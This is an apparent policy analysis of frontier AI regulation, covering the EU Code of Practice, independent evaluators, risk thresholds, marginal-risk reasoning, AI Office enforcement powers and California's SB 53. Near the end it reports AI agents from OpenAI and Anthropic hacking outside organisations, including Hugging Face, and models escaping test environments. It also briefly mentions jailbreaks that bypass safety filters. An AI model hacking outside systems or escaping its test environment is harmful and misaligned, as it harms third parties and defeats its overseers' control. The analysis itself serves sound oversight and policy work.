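The evaluators' independence is therefore important, but the Code's definition of it is open to interpretation. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. A laboratory that the developer owns would plainly fail this test, but a small firm that gets a third of its income from one developer is harder to classify.

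The AI Office has begun to work on requirements for evaluators whom companies engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, sought experts to discuss these requirements at a workshop. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. Experts from 19 organisations attended on 15 July, and the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on qualification and independence.

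The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants responded positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its written replies are its current views and may change.

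AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes more concrete rules for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and the evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter would allow them to charge an ordinary fee, but they should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.

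The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, includes questions about who could grade embedded evaluators, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

Strict criteria from the AI Office could make external testing more credible but also easier to avoid, at least until more evaluators met the standard. The fewer evaluators qualify, the more easily a company can show that it searched for one and found none.

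After release, Measure 3.5 also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Its disclosure policy may not let it delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The access gives evaluators a chance to find weaknesses that tests before release missed, but "similarly safe or safer" models are again exempt.

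### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Under the shortcut in Appendix 2, a company compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. If the comparison succeeds, the company mainly avoids outside scrutiny and, in some cases, the six-monthly updates. It must still assess the new model's risks, run internal evaluations and write a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

A model can qualify as a reference if it has been through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases the company must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

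Under these terms, a model may serve as a safe reference even if nobody could exclude dangerous capabilities in it and it never passed the Code's own test. Claude Opus 4, for example, is old enough. This matters mostly for smaller or cheaper models, because the leading models of 2026 would score well above Opus 4 on any test that could still distinguish them from it.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

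1. The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art.
3. The company knows of no difference, including in capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

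The reference to safeguards matters because the Code compares individual versions of models here. Anthropic could not treat Mythos 5.1 as similarly safe just because it has the same weights as Fable 5.1. It would also have to consider whether the different safeguards materially increased the risk, taking into account that only vetted users have access to Mythos 5.1.

Minor capability gains that a company may disregard can also add up. A model that passes the comparison still goes through the full assessment, so it can become the reference for the next one. After five steps, each too small to matter, the latest model might be much more capable than the original reference. OpenAI was considering this kind of drift in 2025 when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. Appendix 2 does not expressly require a company to compare the latest model with the first in the chain, although a large cumulative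 gain could give the company reasonable grounds for doubt.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the duties it had skipped.

### Two models that both score 97%

Suppose a company wants to use Model A, an eligible reference, to show that its new Model B is similarly safe in biology. The company's benchmark has 200 questions, but the answer key is wrong for six of them. Both models answer the other 194 correctly, so both score 97%. The company also gives each model 20 longer tasks on finding out why an experiment failed. Model A completes 4 of them and Model B completes 13.

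On the benchmark alone, Model B meets the score condition, because its score is no higher than Model A's. The margin of error gives no warning either. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is about 1.2 percentage points here. That figure estimates how much the score might vary with another set of similar questions. It does not measure how much better a model could do on harder ones.

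Several other parts of the test should catch the difference:

| Requirement | Why Model B should fail |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks at least state of the art | A test that both models have topped out on is unlikely to qualify. If the 20 tasks count as a relevant benchmark, Model B's score is higher. |
| No materially different risk scenario | Model B might help a beginner recover from failures that would have ended the attempt with Model A. |
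| No known difference that materially raises the risk | The company knows that Model B completed 13 tasks and Model A only 4. |
| A sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty | Equal scores at the ceiling put no limit on how far apart the models are. |

The result is less certain if the company never ran the 20 tasks, because there is then no *known* difference in capability. The company may still have other reasonable grounds for concern, such as having trained Model B with much more computing power or advertising it as better at laboratory work. It must also still run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing, so it could not easily justify relying on the saturated benchmark alone. But if it concludes that Model B is similarly safe, it does not have to let an external evaluator test the model for biological risk, before or after release.

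## Who sets the level of acceptable risk

A duty to show that risk is acceptable is only as strict as the level that counts as acceptable. Under the EU Code, the company sets that level through the criteria it writes for Measure 4.1. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but they also let the developer decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

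An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model. The safeguards stop 99% of them, and each attempt that gets through has a 0.1% chance of ending in a successful attack. The expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) × 0.001 = 0.01 a year,

or about one every 100 years. If the safeguards stop only 95%, then 50 attempts get through instead of 10, and the figure rises to 0.05, or one every 20 years.

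The EU Code, the state laws and the federal order of June 2026 do not specify which of these figures is acceptable. Companies could therefore follow the Code's procedure with equal care and still need different safeguards. A company with a limit of 0.1 could release the model with either set of safeguards, one with a limit of 0.02 would need the better set, and one with a limit of 0.001 would need something better still.

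Regulators in other industries publish numerical limits on acceptable risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. If each successful attack in the example killed 1,000 people, even the lower figure of 0.01 would be 10,000 times the most lenient of those limits. The comparison is rough because some of these limits apply to a single site, such as a tunnel, while people use an AI model all over the world.

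### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, when it can significantly help with known chemical or biological weapons. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. CB-1 sets no such limit, so readers cannot tell from it how many attacks Anthropic would tolerate.

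Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. To translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm.

The invented example can serve as a very simple risk model. Let *A* be the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds once it is past the safeguards, and *L* the highest acceptable number of successful attacks a year. The safeguards must then stop at least this share of attempts:

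1 − *L* / (*A* × *p*).

A more capable model gives attackers better help, which raises *p*. With 1,000 attempts a year, the requirement changes as follows:

| Chance of success (*p*) | Share to stop if the limit is 0.01 | Share to stop if the limit is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | None | None |
| 0.01% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

With a limit of 0.01, the company needs safeguards once *p* exceeds 0.001%, so it should set its capability threshold there. Raising the limit to 0.05 moves the threshold to 0.005%. A company that picks a capability threshold without a risk limit still accepts some level of risk, but nobody knows what it is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the similar point that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

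Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A capability is only a proxy for harm, and a company may choose the wrong proxy. Risk thresholds can use the same unit for biology and hacking, so that a company does not accidentally tolerate far more danger from one than from the other. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

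They do not want risk thresholds to settle decisions alone, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They consider the results of capability tests "significantly less uncertain". That was a fair judgement in 2024, but it has become weaker as the tests have saturated. A capability threshold is also of little help once a model has crossed it, because the company then has to decide how much risk may remain after safeguards are applied.

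### The inputs that nobody can measure well

The share of attempts that safeguards stop is the easiest input to measure, although tests cover only the attacks that testers think of. The number of attempts is harder to measure because a company can count those it detects on its own service, but not those it misses or those made with stolen weights. Governments have intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know how people use their models, so neither has all the relevant information.

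The chance that an attack succeeds is probably the least certain input, because there are few catastrophic attacks to learn from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without language models, then calculates how much the models add. This should work better for ransomware, which is common, than for engineered pandemics. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* warns that developers may underestimate risk if they ignore attackers' incentives, and overestimate it if they ignore the friction that slows things down in society.

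In the example, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% would increase the expected number of attacks tenfold, while the choice between the two sets of safeguards changes it only fivefold. A company whose safeguards stop 95% of attempts could assume a 0.01% chance of success, report a risk of 0.005, and look safer than a competitor that stopped 99% but assumed 0.1%.

### Attempts to define intolerable risk

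At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting these thresholds by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, leaving a margin for error, and involving several groups. It also recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data.

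Their definition of intolerable risk includes catastrophic attacks, but also severe harm to human rights, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social norms, some of which are very hard to quantify. They recommend thresholds for some outcomes but present their work as a template and explicitly do not draw red lines. Governments and companies would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

By the end of 2025, companies had made little progress on defining their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it reviewed below 25% on this criterion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still states main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Such words may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether the risk is within a limit.

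*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds and often leave out a safety margin. It also finds no settled way to combine different risks into an overall judgement. A company might have to add up deaths from a biological attack, money lost to hackers and violations of people's rights, or decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Signatories of the EU Code face this problem in practice because the Code requires them to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one.

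### Marginal risk

Some developers assess the risk their model adds, called marginal risk, rather than the total risk. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which might be the world before modern AI, the developer's previous model, or a rival's model.

In October 2025, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has since replaced the version they studied, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. The table gives its wording and that of the five other frameworks as they stood in October 2025:

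| Developer | Date of framework | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | May justify proceeding "based partly on a marginal risk analysis" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models |
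| Meta | February 2025 | Critical threshold applies only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

These clauses differ in strength. OpenAI's clause expressly allowed weaker safeguards, but only if the company rigorously confirmed what the rival had done, announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Microsoft's and Amazon's clauses affected how the companies measured a model's capability, and Amazon's did not mention rival models at all.

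Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic author defending the change, points out that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

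Under the current policy, if Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must still analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. This analysis makes it easier for outsiders to see when risk is high, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop when it is.

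### When the comparison makes sense

There is a good case for considering marginal risk. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, a company that delays its own release to improve a filter may protect nobody. Comparisons are also easier than absolute estimates, because catastrophes are rare. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing threat such as cyberattacks. They want companies to express that increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

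The argument for weakening safeguards to match a rival's is less convincing. It works best if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose the rival's model is equally capable but stops only 95% of attempts, and half of the 1,000 attempts already go there. If the first company stops 99% of the rest, 30 attempts get through across both models, and the expected number of successful attacks is 0.03 a year. If it lowers its own rate to 95%, 50 get through and the expected number rises to 0.05. Weakening its safeguards would make no difference only if all the attackers had already moved to the rival.

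Williams and colleagues add that attackers may gain from using two models together, and that accidents such as harmful health advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. A company may also be wrong about its rival, because it has trouble measuring its own model's capabilities and knows much less about someone else's safeguards.

Accepted risk can rise gradually even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose each company may release a model that adds no more than 0.01 successful attacks a year to the risk from models already available. Twenty such releases could add 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years, with every company within its limit. If the companies instead shared a limit of 0.01 above the risk before the first of these models, the first release could use it up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers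 are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

Marginal risk can look smallest when the total is largest. A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, calls the concept "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". It argues that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputes this with an example of three developers, each with an independent risk of 80%. If those are risks of causing a catastrophe, the total is 99.2%, but the third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. The reply's arithmetic is correct, but such a small marginal risk when catastrophe is almost certain is also a reason not to let marginal risk decide whether a release is acceptable.

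It is unclear whether EU law allows companies to reason this way. The Code's security rules let companies compare their models with those whose weights are already public, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may also compare themselves with competitors when judging safety risks such as misuse. If they may, a careless competitor could make it easier for every signatory to call its own risk acceptable.

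### Whether public authorities should set the number

The main argument for a public limit is that most of the people who bear the risk do not profit from it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the US regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Anthropic itself writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate. A common limit would also stop companies from competing by accepting more risk, while leaving them free to find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

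The main argument against such a limit is that it is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company has met it. A precise figure may hide large uncertainties, and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. The regulator might then have to make its own estimates, which would take expertise and access to company data. It would also have to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines, and people disagree about how to do that. The regulator could keep useful models off the market by setting the limit too low, or officially approve a dangerous level of risk by setting it too high.

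These objections are strongest against a single number that automatically permits or forbids a release. Koessler and colleagues describe softer uses, in which crossing a threshold could require a company to notify the regulator or run further tests, and the regulator might or might not have a veto. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" with a limit for each component of an AI system's risk, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

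An authority could also start by standardizing the assumptions behind companies' risk estimates. If it published a range for the number of serious attempts and their chance of success, every company would have to use the same figures for the quantities that are hardest to measure. Differences between their estimates would then better reflect differences in their safeguards, and the authority would have a better basis for choosing a limit later.

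## What the EU AI Office can check and stop

Each developer that follows the EU Code sets its own level of acceptable risk, so a bad decision stands unless someone has the power to examine and overrule it. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to act. They supervise many of the products that other companies build on a model, but not the model itself.

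The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, test models, require companies to change or withdraw them, and impose fines. Companies do not need its permission to release a model.

### When the Model Report arrives

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. A report that arrives on the day of release is therefore on time, although the law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the deadline before market placement.

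The company may also submit its full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe any material changes that affect them. The detailed record of tests and safeguards and any reports from external evaluators can follow. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees the full evidence that the model's safeguards work.

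The Office will usually know something about the model before then. Article 52 of the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computation threshold. The Code's deadlines for approving and sending the company's framework mean that the Office should also have it, with its risk tiers, about a week before release. With this information, the Office can question the tiers but cannot check which one the model falls into.

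### The four powers and their conditions

The Commission's powers are in four articles of the Act, which the European Commission's online edition gives as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documentation and other information | The documentation is what the Act already requires. Anything further must be necessary for assessing compliance. |
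| 92 | Evaluate the model | The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Either the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk. |
| 93 | Require measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Mitigation also requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". |
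| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to answer preliminary findings. |

The Commission can request information under Article 91 without suspecting a violation. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. A company can be fined just for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

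Article 92 matters most for a model whose dangerous capabilities nobody can exclude, because it lets the Office evaluate the model itself rather than rely only on the company's results. The Office can start an evaluation on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Office could therefore ask for a version without refusal training to measure what the model can do, then test separately how well the safeguards contain it.

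The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This helps in testing safeguards, because a company that could read the evaluators' jailbreaks could block only those and leave the underlying weakness in place.

The rules for the Commission's experts are more specific than the Code's definition of an independent evaluator. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert.

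Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that bring a company into line with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so the Commission cannot use this power to make a company redo a poor risk assessment. It can instead fine the company for infringing Article 55, or evaluate the model and request mitigation if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern.

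It is unclear how that last condition applies when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the Office finds that a model passes every biology test, but nobody knows whether it could help a beginner make a weapon. If the evaluators also find a jailbreak that reliably bypasses the filters, the concern is probably substantiated. If they find only that the company has not proved the risk is acceptable, it may not be. Under the Code, a signatory must determine that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. After release, the Commission largely has to justify intervening.

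Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the most drastic measures, yet they have the lightest express condition because they have no separate evaluation requirement. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but a recall cannot retrieve copies of weights that people have already downloaded.

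A company that does not comply with a "request" under Article 93 can face a fine. The Office can also open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The maximum fine depends on the company's worldwide turnover. It is €600 million for a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any turnover below €500 million. A company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

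### Whether the Commission can block a release

The Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to the press report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 92 does not expressly limit evaluations to models already on the market, so the Commission may be able to evaluate a model before release, but the Act does not require a company to wait for an evaluation.

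Article 5(3) of the procedural rules comes closest to giving the European Commission a veto. It allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available". The order requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first look. The Commission can issue it before opening formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

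This power depends on the Commission acting in time, because the Act lets a release go ahead if the Commission does nothing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it released the model 27 days later. The Commission's powers were already in force, so it could have asked for the evidence or for access to the model. An approval system would have required OpenAI to wait for an answer.

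An interim order requires an apparent infringement as well as danger. A company could argue that it has assessed the risk, added safeguards and found the result acceptable, as the Code requires. The Commission would then have to explain why this probably fell short of Article 55.

A company may not be able to infringe Article 55 through a model it has not released, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that a company must assess and mitigate risks beforehand to comply on the day of release, and that an order against a release concerns the market rather than research. That reading seems reasonable, but a company with a valuable model ready to launch would have a strong incentive to contest it.

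A company could also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the procedural rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings. Neither paragraph mentions blocking a model. The Commission might defend the power as necessary for effective proceedings, but the Act's text offers limited support for that argument.

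Without an interim order, the process could be slow. Suppose a company sends its full Model Report three weeks after release, and the Office takes a week to read it. The Office then gives the company two weeks to answer questions and spends 20 business days evaluating the model, the period that the Code suggests for most of a company's own evaluations. The Commission would not have the evaluation it needs to request mitigation until ten weeks after release. It could shorten this to eight weeks by skipping the questions and investigating systemic risk directly, but the model would still be in use during that time.

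### What signing the Code changes

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter. Soares (2026) confirms in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had still not signed in late July 2026.

Signing a code of practice does not create the "presumption of compliance" that Martino Lena describes. Article 55(2), reproduced in full in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. Article 56, as given in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, does not add one for codes. It directs the AI Office and the AI Board to ensure that codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including how to identify systemic risks.

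The difference matters most when a company has followed the Code's procedure but set its tiers too high. The Commission would have to rebut a presumption of compliance, but without one it can treat the company's adherence as evidence and still conclude that the safeguards do not meet Article 55.

The same reasoning weakens the Code's promise not to proceed until the risk is acceptable. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code does not create legally binding obligations. The rule that stops a release, Measure 4.2, is in the Code and not in the Act, so the Commission could not fine a signatory merely for releasing a model without deciding whether its risk was acceptable. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate risk as Article 55 requires. The broken promise would be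 good evidence of that failure, since the company had accepted the Code as a way to comply.

Signing a code of practice can still affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Adhering to them in good faith would presumably lower it, and a company that ignored them would probably not get the same reduction.

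A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other means, and the Act does not define which means are adequate. Meta, for example, could present its own framework, whose February 2025 version used a marginal-risk test for the critical threshold. The Commission would have to decide whether that test was adequate, without the Code's list of compulsory steps as a benchmark.

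Meta must explain more than a signatory of the Code of Practice, but it has not promised to give the Office a Model Report at release. The Office may have to make a formal request under Article 91 to see comparable evidence.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the Office, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In the requests, however, the Office assumed that companies had already prepared their documentation and had either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

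Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She added that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes qualified people, experience and time.

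Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The same uncertainty about unreleased models affects interim orders. A narrow reading of the Act would leave a company's internal use of its most capable models largely outside the Commission's reach, even if the company had promised under the Code to manage the risks of that use.

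The Office also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. After OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Office has since gained some of its own sources. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate advises the Office on scientific work, including testing and evaluation.

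Few staff do the daily work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the evaluation unit. Two days later, Soares quoted a Commission official's figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole Office. The 36 and the 38 may be different counts of the same team. The Code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter. A team of 38 would have between 2.5 and 7.6 people per company, and each company may release several models a year.

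The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with areas such as cyber risk, but warned against neglecting biology and loss of control just because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, also reported that safety and security were expected to come first.

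Fines may provoke a political backlash. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most leading AI developers are American. The enforcement steps reported so far under the AI Act do not include any fines or restrictions on models.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

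Two ideas would let outsiders examine models before release. The Office's workshop on embedded evaluations, planned for January 2027, will consider whether evaluators should see models used only inside a company, along with training data, usage logs and incident records. The European Commission also asks whether companies should tell evaluators in advance about new training methods, and whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. Continuous access would address the problem of timing, because an evaluator could follow a model through development instead of starting with the report. But the workshop is only gathering expert opinion, and these evaluators would not be EU officials.

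Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, Martino Lena reports. On 1 December, the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács also called for an international agreement on safe AI development (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

The Commission probably could not place permanent teams inside AI companies under its current powers. Article 92 allows access similar to an employee's, but each request must state its purpose, reasons and time limit, which suits a specific investigation better than a permanent presence. A permanent team would need the companies' agreement or a change in the law. It could warn the Commission earlier, but it could not block a release unless it was also given that power.

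### Enforcing definitions that companies wrote

Martino Lena mainly objects that the Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over. Companies make the judgements behind their safety claims, and the Office then checks whether they did what they described.

One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because the model might have been able to do the tasks it refused. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If a risk tier began at 60%, the scoring rule alone would decide whether the model reached it.

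Martino Lena does not want the Office to fix such rules, and considers set safety standards overly optimistic while the technology moves so fast. Lena proposes instead that the Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies have to make such judgements. Each company would have to state and justify its choice at each point, which would let the Office identify and challenge outliers. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly warns that the discretion the Act leaves to companies could dilute the limits on AI agents, and adds that governments struggle to pay for the expertise that oversight requires.

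Under the Act, a company's definitions do not bind the Commission, which can find that a company infringed Article 55 even if it followed its own framework faithfully. The Office has also begun to develop its own definition through its work on who counts as a qualified independent evaluator.

This reply would be stronger if the Commission had published its own view of adequate mitigation. Article 101 allows a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct. A company could argue that its conduct was neither if it had sent the Office its tiers, explained its scoring rules and heard no objection. The Office can weaken that defence by objecting to lax criteria when it first receives a framework. It can do this before the model is on the market and without ordering anyone to stop.

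## California's SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Each developer decides what to commit to in its framework, but breaking those commitments violates California law, while it does not necessarily violate EU law.

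In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". According to the committee, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, and "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A general-purpose model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train initially and another 4 × 10^25 to refine is therefore a frontier model.

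A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenues. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller developer must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as its intended uses and supported languages. It must also report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

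Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue test. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

Crossing the computation threshold does not bring in any particular safeguard. That depends on the capability thresholds that each developer writes for itself.

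### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
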